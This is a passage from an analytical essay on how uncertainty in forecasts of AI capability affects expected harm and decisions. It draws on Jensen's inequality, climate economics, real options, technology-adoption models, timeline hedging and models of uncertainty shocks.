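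These percentages may not apply to other kinds of harm. Economists expect slow adoption and other bottlenecks to dampen AI's effect on growth, but a criminal who uses AI to find software flaws doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. If that kind of harm responds more strongly to capability than growth does, it will differ more between scenarios, and both uncertainty and disagreement about the pace of AI will account for a greater share of the spread in harm.

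## How a wider forecast changes expected harm when harm is not proportional to capability

The two forecasts both average 100 hours, but one gives even odds of 90 and 110 hours and the other gives even odds of 20 and 180. If harm rises with the square of task length, AI that can complete 100-hour tasks still causes $100 billion of harm, but AI that can complete 200-hour tasks causes $400 billion. Average harm is then $101 billion under the narrow forecast and $164 billion under the wide one. The wide forecast has the higher average because AI that reaches 180 hours causes $224 billion more harm than AI at 100 hours, while AI that stops at 20 hours causes only $96 billion less.

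This is an example of *Jensen's inequality*. Let C be the level of capability and L(C) the loss at that level. If L is convex, meaning that each further unit of capability adds more harm than the one before, and C is uncertain, then

E[L(C)] > L(E[C])

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. To see why, draw the straight line that touches the curve at the average capability. A convex curve lies above this line everywhere else. The average height of the line over all outcomes is its height at the average capability, L(E[C]), so the average height of the curve must be greater. If L is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less harm, the curve lies below the line and the inequality reverses.

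An approximation gives the size of the effect:

E[L(C)] ≈ L(μ) + ½L''(μ)σ²

Here μ is expected capability, σ² is the variance of the forecast, L'(μ) is the slope of the loss function at μ, and L''(μ) is the rate at which that slope changes. The formula comes from replacing the curve near μ with a parabola, L(μ) + L'(μ)(C − μ) + ½L''(μ)(C − μ)², and taking the average. The middle term drops out because C − μ averages to zero, and the average of (C − μ)² is the variance. In the example, L'' is 0.02 everywhere, so the narrow forecast's variance of 100 adds $1 billion to expected harm and the wide forecast's variance of 6,400 adds $64 billion.

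The formula is exact in this case because the loss function is a parabola. For other loss functions, it can be far off when the forecast is wide. Suppose each extra unit of capability multiplies harm by e (about 2.7) and the forecast is a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, uncertainty multiplies expected harm by 1.65, while the formula gives 1.5. With a standard deviation of 3, uncertainty multiplies expected harm by 90, while the formula gives 5.5.

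A mean-preserving spread raises expected harm under every convex loss function, but a larger variance alone may not. The earlier lopsided forecast, with its 1% chance of 1,000 hours, has a smaller variance than even odds of 0 and 200 hours. But if harm rises with the cube of task length, it implies about 2.7 times as much expected harm.

### Which AI harms accelerate?

Harm from cyberattacks could grow faster than AI capability because AI may increase both the number of attacks and the damage from each one. If both rise in proportion to capability, total harm rises with the square of capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $49.65 billion in harm from high-volume attacks and $18 billion from elite intrusions if anyone could use it through a public interface. The paper notes that the number of attacks may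 come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers, which would push harm above these estimates. The figures are modelled, and nobody has yet observed the losses at several levels of capability that would be needed to show how harm changes as capability rises.

Other risks may level off. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance that an AI agent takes at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps before someone reviews its work. Under this formula, the chance rises less than in proportion to T, although the paper describes it as rising faster than in proportion when h is small. If h is 1%, the chance is 39.5% after 50 steps, 63.4% after 100 and 86.6% after 200. Uncertainty about T therefore lowers the average chance. If T is equally likely to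 be 50 or 150, the average is 58.7%, compared with 63.4% if T is known to be 100.

The paper multiplies this chance by the severity of the harm and by how far it spreads, so total harm could still accelerate if companies give more capable agents both longer tasks and wider access to their systems. The chance of at least one harmful action also doesn't count repeated ones. The expected number of harmful actions is h × T, which rises in a straight line with T.

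Many harms probably accelerate at first as capability grows and level off later, since criminals can't steal more than their victims own and a disease can't infect more people than there are. A wider forecast then raises expected harm if most of its range lies where harm is accelerating, and lowers it if most lies where harm is leveling off.

The evidence is too thin to say where current forecasts lie. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, for most risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are. It also considers a wide range of paths to 2030 plausible, from a plateau near current capabilities to dramatic acceleration. In the approximation, σ² is large, but for most harms researchers have not measured L'' and may not even know its sign.

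### Danger thresholds

Some harms may begin only when AI reaches a particular level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Suppose a forecast of capability is a normal curve with a mean of 10 on an arbitrary scale. The table gives the chance of crossing two possible thresholds.

| Danger threshold | Standard deviation of 2 | Standard deviation of 4 |
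|---|---|---|
| 14 (above the average) | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 8 (below the average) | 84.1% | 69.1% |

A threshold of 14 is two standard deviations above the average of 10 when the standard deviation is 2, but only one when the standard deviation is 4. Doubling the spread therefore makes the dangerous outcome about seven times as likely. If crossing the threshold causes $1 trillion of harm, expected harm rises from $23 billion to $159 billion. With a threshold of 8, AI will probably become dangerous under either forecast, but the wider one gives it a higher chance of staying below the threshold, so expected harm falls from $841 billion to $691 billion.

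The second-order approximation misses both changes. Harm is flat on either side of the threshold, so L'' is zero at the average and the formula implies that spread has no effect. An assessor who expects a sharp threshold has to directly calculate the chance of crossing it.

Widening a symmetric forecast around a fixed average makes AI more likely to cross a threshold above the average and less likely to cross one below it. If the forecast has a long upper tail, widening it around the same average also lowers its median, so AI can become less likely to cross a threshold at the average or even slightly above it.

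### The race between capability and safeguards

A threshold may also depend on time. A dangerous capability does less harm if safeguards are ready when it arrives, so the harm depends on the gap between the two dates. Suppose experts expect the capability in six years and the safeguards in four, and each date has a standard deviation of one year. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, the gap averages two years and has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years (the square root of 1² + 1²). The chance that the capability arrives first is 7.9%. If experts become less sure when the capability will arrive, and the standard deviation of that date rises to three years, the chance rises to 26%.

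If experts instead expect the capability in four years and the safeguards in six, the same loss of confidence lowers the chance that the capability arrives first from 92% to 74%. Wider uncertainty helps here because the most likely outcome, in which the capability arrives before the safeguards, is bad.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that unpredictability is dangerous partly because it undermines preparation. These figures support that argument only if safeguards are on course to be ready in time. The paper also describes safety researchers as perpetually catching up. If they are expected to finish late, a wider forecast around the same dates makes a good outcome more likely. Unpredictability could still do harm in other ways, such as by leading governments to prepare for the wrong threat.

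The two dates may also be correlated. If faster AI progress also speeds up research on safeguards, safeguards tend to arrive early when the capability does. In the first example, with the wider forecast, a correlation of 0.8 between the dates lowers the chance that the capability arrives first from 26% to 19%. An assessor therefore needs a forecast of the gap between the dates, which two separate forecasts won't provide.

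### The precedent from climate economics

Climate economists have worked on the same problem with better data on how harm grows. Their main uncertain quantity is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argued that greater uncertainty implies greater expected damage, because economic models consistently show damage accelerating with warming. They were responding to politicians who treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions.

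Lewandowsky and colleagues drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity from a distribution with a long upper tail, and kept its average at 3°C while raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C, which many people regard as fairly safe, also rose, from 0.9% to 42.5%. When they set damage equal to the square of warming, average damage still rose from 9.27 to 14.83 units, because the extra hot outcomes added more damage than the extra mild ones avoided.

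They also cite a damage function favoured by the economist William Nordhaus, in which the share of world output lost is 0.0035T² − 0.0045T for T degrees of warming. Under the second-order formula, which is exact for this function, the same increase in spread roughly doubles the expected loss, from 1.9% to 4.0% of world output.

Flood defences also need to be higher when sea level rise is uncertain. If sea level is certain to rise by 0.5 metres, raising a dike by 0.5 metres keeps the risk of flooding constant. If 0.5 metres is only the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the dike has to rise by about 1 metre. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that this result needs no assumption about economic damage. It does rely on another kind of convexity, because in the underlying model flood frequency grows exponentially with sea level.

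In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2°C to 1.5°C and left the top at 4.5°C. In *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser asked whether this apparently good news could be bad. They started with a distribution that gave a 66% chance of 3°C, then moved part of that chance to milder outcomes of 0.9°C and 1.4°C. To keep the average constant, they raised the rest from 3°C to about 3.3°C. Under their standard assumptions, society should pay more to avoid climate change after this shift, even though the chance of extreme warming is the same.

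They also derived the exact condition for this result when society's aversion to risk stays constant in proportion to its consumption. Let D(T) be the share of consumption lost at warming T, and let γ measure aversion to risk. A mean-preserving spread raises the amount society should pay whenever

D''(T) > −γD'(T)² / (1 − D(T))

If γ is positive, the right-hand side is negative, so a wider forecast will make society worse off even if damage levels off slightly. This is because losing a dollar hurts a poorer society more than a richer one. The welfare loss from an AI harm could therefore accelerate even as the dollar loss levels off.

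The climate argument applies only partly to AI. Climate economists measure warming in degrees and largely agree that each additional degree does more damage than the last. AI researchers have no agreed unit of capability, and whether harm accelerates depends on the unit they choose.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Expected harm is finite in these examples because the extreme outcomes are rare enough, but it can also be infinite. Suppose that a $1 billion loss has a 10% chance, and that each loss ten times larger is only five times rarer. The $1 billion loss then adds $0.1 billion to expected harm, the $10 billion loss adds $0.2 billion, and the $100 billion loss adds $0.4 billion. The sum grows without limit as larger losses are included, so any finite estimate depends on the largest loss the assessor counts. If each loss ten times larger were instead twenty times rarer, the contributions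 would halve at each step and would total $0.2 billion.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can produce this kind of "fat" tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly. Suppose that future economic growth, after climate damage, follows a normal curve with an unknown standard deviation. Economists have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and averaging over its possible values produces a distribution with much fatter tails than a normal curve. As consumption falls towards zero, a risk-averse society places a rapidly increasing value on each remaining unit. In Weitzman's model, this value grows faster than the probability of disaster shrinks, so society would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. He called this result the *dismal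 theorem*.

Weitzman made the infinite answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. But nobody knows what that minimum should be. If society values its survival at 100 times annual consumption, roughly as people value their own lives, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. A cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on this choice, and more data on ordinary outcomes does little to inform it.

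Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which would commit society to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, it holds only if a standard measure of risk aversion is greater than 1 + k, where a larger k means a thinner tail. He estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. With k at 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, but Weitzman suggested a value of 2.

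These data are weaker evidence about a global catastrophe than about national ones. A collapsing country can usually trade with its neighbours or receive aid, but no outside trade or aid would be available in a global collapse. Weitzman argued that we can learn little from past experience about events far outside it.

Another of Nordhaus's objections is more useful for AI policy. The theorem contains no policies, and a terrible outcome affects a decision only if the decision can change its probability or severity. If no available safeguard would prevent the worst AI catastrophe, its size gives no reason to choose one safeguard over another.

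In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three climate-economy models that governments use. They ran each model 100,000 times and measured the tails of the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Two models, DICE and PAGE, had thin tails, though PAGE's thin tail partly reflects its builders' choice to put upper and lower limits on every uncertain input. The third, FUND, had tails so fat that the average did not exist, but only when the model gave heavy weight to the distant future. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers, and the final version of their paper (2022) reports that these give the theorem "qualified support". They cite other economists who found that the theorem's result disappears once a model allows society to cut emissions or to change how much it saves and invests.

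Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus accepted part of those ideas. He distinguished *strong tail dominance*, in which the best policy keeps changing as the analysis includes ever rarer events, from *weak tail dominance*, in which rare events matter a great deal but the best policy eventually stops changing. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of strong tail dominance, but he named asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among possibilities that deserve attention.

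Weak tail dominance seems to describe AI risk better. Expected harm is finite if an assessor puts any finite value on the survival of civilisation. But if that value is $10,000 trillion, each extra 0.1 percentage points of probability in the tail adds $10 trillion to expected harm, so a slightly wider forecast could matter more than a large change in the average.

### Is this already part of expected harm?

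All of these calculations are of expected harm, so a critic could accept them and still deny that spread is a separate risk factor. For Jensen's inequality and thresholds, the critic is right. When harm rises with the square of task length, the wide forecast of 20 or 180 hours implies $164 billion of expected harm, and so does a forecast of 128 hours with no uncertainty. Someone who cares only about expected harm should treat the two alike. Adding a penalty for uncertainty to the wide forecast would count the same danger twice.

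The weak claim still holds, because an assessor who looks up the harm at the average capability gets $100 billion instead of $164 billion.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also observe that a wider forecast of warming makes damage more uncertain, and that an assessment of total risk should take this into account. This does not support the strong claim. Jensen's inequality gives no reason to count the added uncertainty about damage. Risk aversion would give a reason, but a measure of harm based on welfare already includes risk aversion.

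Lewandowsky and colleagues also argue that disagreement among experts makes high risks more likely. In their example, experts give an average probability of 20% to crossing a temperature threshold, and greater disagreement makes it more likely that the true risk is far above 20%. It also makes a risk far below 20% more likely. If the assessor weights every expert equally, the overall chance of crossing is 20% however much they disagree, and expected harm does not change.

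The dismal theorem is the hardest case for the critic, because expected loss can't be used to rank two policies when it is infinite under both. Even so, Weitzman suggested that the theorem might make it unnecessary to assume a separate aversion to uncertainty, since ordinary expected utility theory already explains why people should fear a catastrophe whose probability they can't determine.

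## Irreversible decisions, waiting and hedging

Even when gains and losses are proportional to capability, a wider forecast can change the best decision if the decision is irreversible and the decision-maker will know more later. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a data centre whose earnings depend on how capable AI becomes and are $110 million on average. It can't recover the money once it has built the data centre. If it waits a year, it will learn exactly what the data centre would earn, but waiting costs $8 million whether or not it then builds.

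| Possible earnings (equal odds) | Average profit from building now | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $90m or $130m | $10m | $7m |
| $70m or $150m | $10m | $17m |

A company that waits builds only if the news is good. Under the wide forecast, it makes $50 million half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $25 million, or $17 million after the $8 million cost of waiting. Under the narrow forecast, it makes $30 million half the time, which averages $15 million, or $7 million after the same cost.

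The benefit of waiting is the loss the company avoids. Under the narrow forecast, it has an even chance of avoiding a $10 million loss, which is worth $5 million, less than the $8 million cost of waiting. Under the wide forecast, the avoided loss is $30 million, so the same chance is worth $15 million. Waiting is better when the two possible earnings are each more than $26 million from the average.

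Only the lower half of the forecast affects this comparison, so a forecast that widens only upwards gives the company no extra reason to wait. If the good outcome rises from $150 million to $250 million, both strategies gain $50 million on average and waiting still leads by $7 million.

The result also depends on the investment being hard to reverse and on the company learning something while it waits. If the company could sell a disappointing data centre for $90 million, building now under the wide forecast would be worth $20 million, more than waiting. If it learned nothing during a year's delay, it would still build, and the project would be worth $2 million after the cost of waiting.

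### Quasi-option value and real options

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974 for a planner deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn later how much the land is worth in each state. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of the information as

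quasi-option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ is the future benefit if the land stays wild and B₁ is the future benefit if the planner develops it later. In both terms the planner leaves the land alone for now. In the first, the planner sees the benefits before choosing between them, and in the second the planner chooses by their averages. The value can't be negative, because taking the larger of two quantities is a convex operation and Jensen's inequality applies. For the data centre it is $5 million under the narrow forecast and $15 million under the wide one.

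Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in 1994. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call a right of this kind over a physical project a *real option*. Fisher argued that the two theories are equivalent, since learning more and being able to postpone a decision are each worthless without the other.

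The value of the information and the value of being free to wait can still differ in size. Under the wide forecast, the information is worth $15 million to a company that has already decided to wait. The freedom to wait adds only $7 million, because the company could have made $10 million by building at once. Fisher's proof cancels terms in a step that is valid only if waiting would be at least as good as building even without new information.

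Neither theory assumes risk aversion. The company in the example treats the two forecasts differently even though it cares only about average profit. Option value therefore supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

### Adopting a technology that may be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't go back. The damage is proportional to the quality of the new technology, so a better technology does more harm in a disaster.

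The planner in the model cares only about average outcomes, and should switch a sector when

gain per year from switching > μλη × loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss is the future output the sector would have produced with the old technology, plus any damage beyond the new technology's output. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the planner gradually allows more sectors to switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

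Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive and cause damage of one to five times a sector's output. They assume a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, by which time the probability of disaster has fallen to about 3%. If it improves faster, by 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

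Faster improvement delays full adoption partly because the potential damage also grows faster. With faster improvement, delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, since most of that benefit lies far in the future. Adoption can still start sooner. With these figures, the formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 9 years under the faster rate and about 18 under the slower one.

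These durations are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values. The model also doesn't generally isolate the effect of spread, because a higher chance of disaster raises average damage too. But they note that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if expected damage is small. Being unable to abandon the new technology matters only when the damage is severe enough that a sector would want to, and a wider forecast makes severe damage more likely.

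In this model, private companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it can slow them down. A regulator can also bar the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date, by which time any disaster would probably have become apparent.

### Learning by waiting or by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how much it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which society discovers harm only through real-world use and so learns nothing by waiting.

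Gans's model has two periods, and the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full adoption the planner chose. For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 3. Full adoption then loses 0.05 on average in the first period, so a planner who ignored learning would not adopt AI.

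If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is nevertheless the best choice. The planner loses 0.05 on average in the first period but learns whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is harmless, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period. The expected total gain, ignoring discounting, is 0.60.

If adoption is irreversible, starting at full scale loses 0.10 on average, because the planner cannot reverse course after discovering harm. Starting at half scale and expanding if no harm appears gains 0.10. So a small irreversible commitment can be worth making for the information it provides, even when its immediate average effect is bad.

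A developer deciding how to release a new model can learn about it through private testing or through release, since some misuse may appear only when many people have access. If the developer offers the model through its own servers, it can withdraw access when it discovers a problem, which it can't do once it has published the model's parameters. A developer that is very unsure what a model can do therefore has a stronger reason to test first, then offer limited access, and publish the parameters later if at all.

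Gans's case for early use is weaker for catastrophic harms. He mainly discusses harms with recent precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his model assumes that damage stops when the planner reverses adoption. If someone used a released model to make a biological weapon, the planner might see no evidence of harm until the catastrophe happened.

### Investment when the path of automation is uncertain

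Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which uncertainty affects how fast AI develops. A planner in the model divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment. Spending on AI raises *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of work tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

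The basic version assumes that the planner knows how much compute each level of automation requires. An optional add-on drops this assumption. Users choose how many automation paths the planner considers possible, the share of tasks at which each path levels off, and the probability of each path. Exactly one path must reach full automation, and the model treats it as the true path. All the paths are identical until they begin to level off.

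Suppose a user gives a 20% probability to a path where automation stops at 40% of tasks, 30% to one where it stops at 70%, and 50% to full automation. Once AI passes 40%, the planner rules out the first path, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 37.5% and 62.5%. Once AI passes 70%, the planner is certain of full automation. At each stage the planner chooses the investment that gives the highest average welfare, taking into account what it will learn later.

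According to Epoch AI, a planner who is uncertain about the path of AI invests less, or later, than one who knows the true path, because the uncertain planner is risk-averse and doubts what the investment will achieve. This would mean that uncertainty slows AI progress itself, so a wider forecast could also lower expected capability at a given date.

However, this comparison changes the average forecast as well as its spread, because every alternative path falls short of full automation. In the example, the compute that would achieve full automation on the true path gives an average of 79% across all paths. A planner who was certain that automation would stop at 79% might also invest less. Comparing that planner with the uncertain one would come closer to isolating the effect of spread.

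GATE also differs from the data centre example because the planner can rule out a path only by training larger models, so delaying investment delays the information. This gives the planner a reason to keep investing, as in Gans's model, although Epoch AI expects the reasons for caution to outweigh it overall.

### When a wide forecast favours acting early

An early investment may give a company the right to make a larger one later, which economists call a *growth option*. Suppose the company in the first example can't yet build at full scale but can spend $20 million on a pilot. The pilot earns nothing, but it is the only way to gain the expertise to build the full data centre next year. That opportunity is worth $15 million on average under the narrow forecast and $25 million under the wide one, so the company should build the pilot only under the wide forecast. A similar argument could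 apply to a government deciding whether to train AI inspectors before it knows whether it will need them.

Investors' uncertainty about a firm's average future profitability can also raise its share price, as Pástor and Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004). Compound growth helps explain why. A firm that grows by 5% a year for 20 years becomes about 2.7 times as large. If its growth rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, its average size after 20 years is about 3.9 times the original, because the gain from faster growth exceeds the loss from no growth.

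They used a model of share prices to work out how much uncertainty would justify the peak prices on the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock exchange. The required uncertainty was high but plausible, which undercuts the claim that the prices must have been irrational. This result doesn't show that investors actually priced the shares this way.

The effect may reverse as a technology spreads. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2007), Pástor and Veronesi modelled investors who learn how productive a new technology is before deciding whether to adopt it on a large scale. At first the uncertainty affects only a few firms, and investors can protect themselves by holding many different shares. As large-scale adoption becomes likely, the whole economy comes to depend on the technology and diversification no longer helps. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing the risk,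 so share prices fall after their initial rise.

A wide range of possible profits might speed up early construction of data centres by pushing up AI companies' share prices, which makes it cheaper for them to raise money. The planner in GATE, by contrast, responds to uncertainty by holding back investment. Uncertainty about profits could also slow investment by companies in other industries, and if many of them wait at once, the whole economy may suffer. Whether uncertainty speeds up or slows AI progress overall is an empirical question.

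### Regulating early or late

Regulators may face irreversible consequences whether they impose a rule or wait. Companies can't recover what they spend complying with a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and some of the harms that a rule would have prevented can't be undone. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

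Suppose a rule costs $100 billion and would prevent either $70 billion or $150 billion of harm, with equal odds. Acting now gains $10 billion on average. If the regulator could wait to learn which amount is right and still prevent all the harm, waiting would gain $25 billion on average, because the regulator would adopt the rule only in the $150 billion case. But a late rule can't prevent harm that occurs during the delay. If that is more than 20% of the total, the regulator should act now.

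A wider forecast still makes waiting more attractive here. With possible harms of $90 billion and $130 billion, the regulator should wait only if doing so would make less than about 8% of the preventable harm unavoidable. With $20 billion and $200 billion, that limit rises to 40%. The case for delay therefore depends on both how uncertain the forecast is and how much harm will occur before the regulator can respond.

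A regulator can also make its own decision easier to reverse, for example by adopting a rule that expires unless the government renews it. Such a rule gives protection now and, if most of its cost falls in later years, limits the loss should the danger prove small. In later work on technologies with uncertain harms, Gans also favours rules that adapt to new evidence.

### Hedging across short and long timelines

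Waiting for better information helps only if it arrives in time to use. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't go away until the change is already happening. By then, governments could take only the crudest measures. He concludes that they should prepare for the whole range of plausible dates, and hedge against an early arrival because that is when the world would be least prepared.

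Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast is for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 28% chance that it arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

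Even a risk-neutral planner has reason to hedge if extra spending on any one plan brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of a plan's budget adds the same amount of benefit. Each plan's best share of the budget is then proportional to the probability of its scenario multiplied by the importance of success there. If short timelines have a 30% chance and success matters twice as much in that case, about 46% of the budget should go to the plan for short timelines. If long timelines were certain, that share would be zero.

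Ord thinks that most governments and academics do too little to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI, but that people who already specialise in AI risk may do too much. One reader replied that most specialists should still concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are working on them, the danger is greater, and a world that resembles the present is easier to plan for. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Another reader doubted that specialists were hedging well, because much research on problems other than controlling AI is planned on the assumption that there will be time to finish it.

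Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to compare how much good people can do if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. It also estimates that the 2035 scenario is 55% to 90% better than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have less influence.

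In a tentative note, Forethought makes the rough judgement that researchers who can start immediately may do most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover if timelines are short, while funders may do more if timelines are somewhat longer, because large sums take time to spend well. It also judges that efforts to improve the future in other ways probably achieve most if fully automating AI research takes more than ten years.

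The note deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, but a plan has to include it. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by one in the 2035 scenario, and that the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario. Before weighting by probability, the 2027 work would do more good, by 2 to 1.4. But if the 2035 scenario were twice as likely, work on it would do more good on average, by 2.8 to 2.

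How well work transfers between scenarios also matters. The reader who favoured short timelines argued that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. Forethought agrees that work aimed at short timelines can build a research community that later moves on to other problems, but adds that postponing all preparation for long timelines has drawbacks. Founding a research field or training students takes years, so it has to begin before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish.

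In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says a common mistake is to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. His essay gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2030 would not start writing it.

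## How economic models represent an uncertainty shock

An *uncertainty shock* is an unexpected rise in the spread of future outcomes, separate from news about their average. If it leads thousands of companies to postpone investments such as data centres at once, output and employment can fall even though nobody's average forecast has changed. Economic models of these shocks show how spread could count as a risk factor of its own.

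### One equation for the level and one for the spread

Let zₜ be productivity in quarter t. A simple model of an uncertainty shock has two equations:

zₜ = (1 − ρ)z* + ρzₜ₋₁ + σₜ₋₁εₜ

σₜ = (1 − φ)σ* + φσₜ₋₁ + ηuₜ

In the first equation, z* is the long-run average of productivity, and ρ is the share of last quarter's deviation from it that carries over into this quarter. The level shock, εₜ, is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The equation multiplies this draw by σₜ₋₁, which sets the size of a typical shock.

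The second equation describes how that size changes. Its usual value is σ*, and φ is the share of any deviation from σ* that carries over to the next period. The uncertainty shock, uₜ, is another random draw, independent of εₜ, and η is its typical size.

Suppose productivity starts at 100, its long-run average, with ρ at 0.9 and σ at 1. A level shock of −1 lowers productivity to 99 and the average forecast for next quarter to 99.1, but leaves the standard deviation of that forecast at 1. An uncertainty shock that doubles σ is a mean-preserving spread. It leaves both current productivity and the average forecast at 100 but widens the 95% forecast range for next quarter's productivity from about 98–102 to about 96–104.

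The first equation uses last quarter's σ, so people know that larger shocks are likely before any arrive. An uncertainty shock therefore does not change productivity at first, and any immediate change in the economy comes from how people respond to the wider range of forecast outcomes.

In *Uncertainty Shocks in a Model of Effective Demand* (2012, revised 2017), Basu and Bundick use equations of this form for household demand instead of productivity. They write them in levels because, with logarithms, a larger spread would also raise the average through Jensen's inequality. The same problem would arise in a model that measures AI capability in doublings of task length. If the forecast is a normal curve on that scale, raising its standard deviation from one doubling to two roughly doubles the average task length in hours, so the uncertainty shock would also greatly increase expected capability.

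*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) models "business conditions", which combine productivity and demand. Each month they change by a random percentage, and the standard deviation of that percentage is twice as large when uncertainty is high as when it is low. Periods of high uncertainty begin about once every three years and have a half-life of two months. Bloom based these figures on 17 jumps in the volatility of the American stock market over 46 years, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

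### From a wider forecast to lower output

In Bloom's model, hiring and firing workers costs money, and so does reselling equipment. A firm therefore hires only when business is good enough, fires only when it is bad enough, and does nothing in between. When uncertainty rises, this middle range widens because waiting becomes more valuable. To offset the effect on hiring, wages would have to fall by 25% for as long as uncertainty stayed high, and to offset the effect on investment, interest rates would have to fall by seven percentage points.

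When firms stop hiring, employment falls because workers continue to leave their jobs. Productivity growth also slows, because efficient firms stop expanding and inefficient ones stop shrinking. When uncertainty fades, firms make the hires they had postponed and employment recovers. These effects occur without risk aversion, since Bloom's firms care only about average profit.

In Basu and Bundick's model, households save more when the future becomes harder to predict. If prices adjust freely, this can raise output, because people work more while spending less, and their extra saving pays for investment. If prices adjust slowly, firms sell less when households cut spending. Firms need fewer hours of work and less equipment, so consumption, investment, employment and output all fall, as they do in the data.

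A central bank can offset much of this fall by cutting interest rates, but American rates were already near zero in late 2008. Basu and Bundick estimate that uncertainty combined with this limit on rate cuts could explain more than a quarter of the drop in output at the time.

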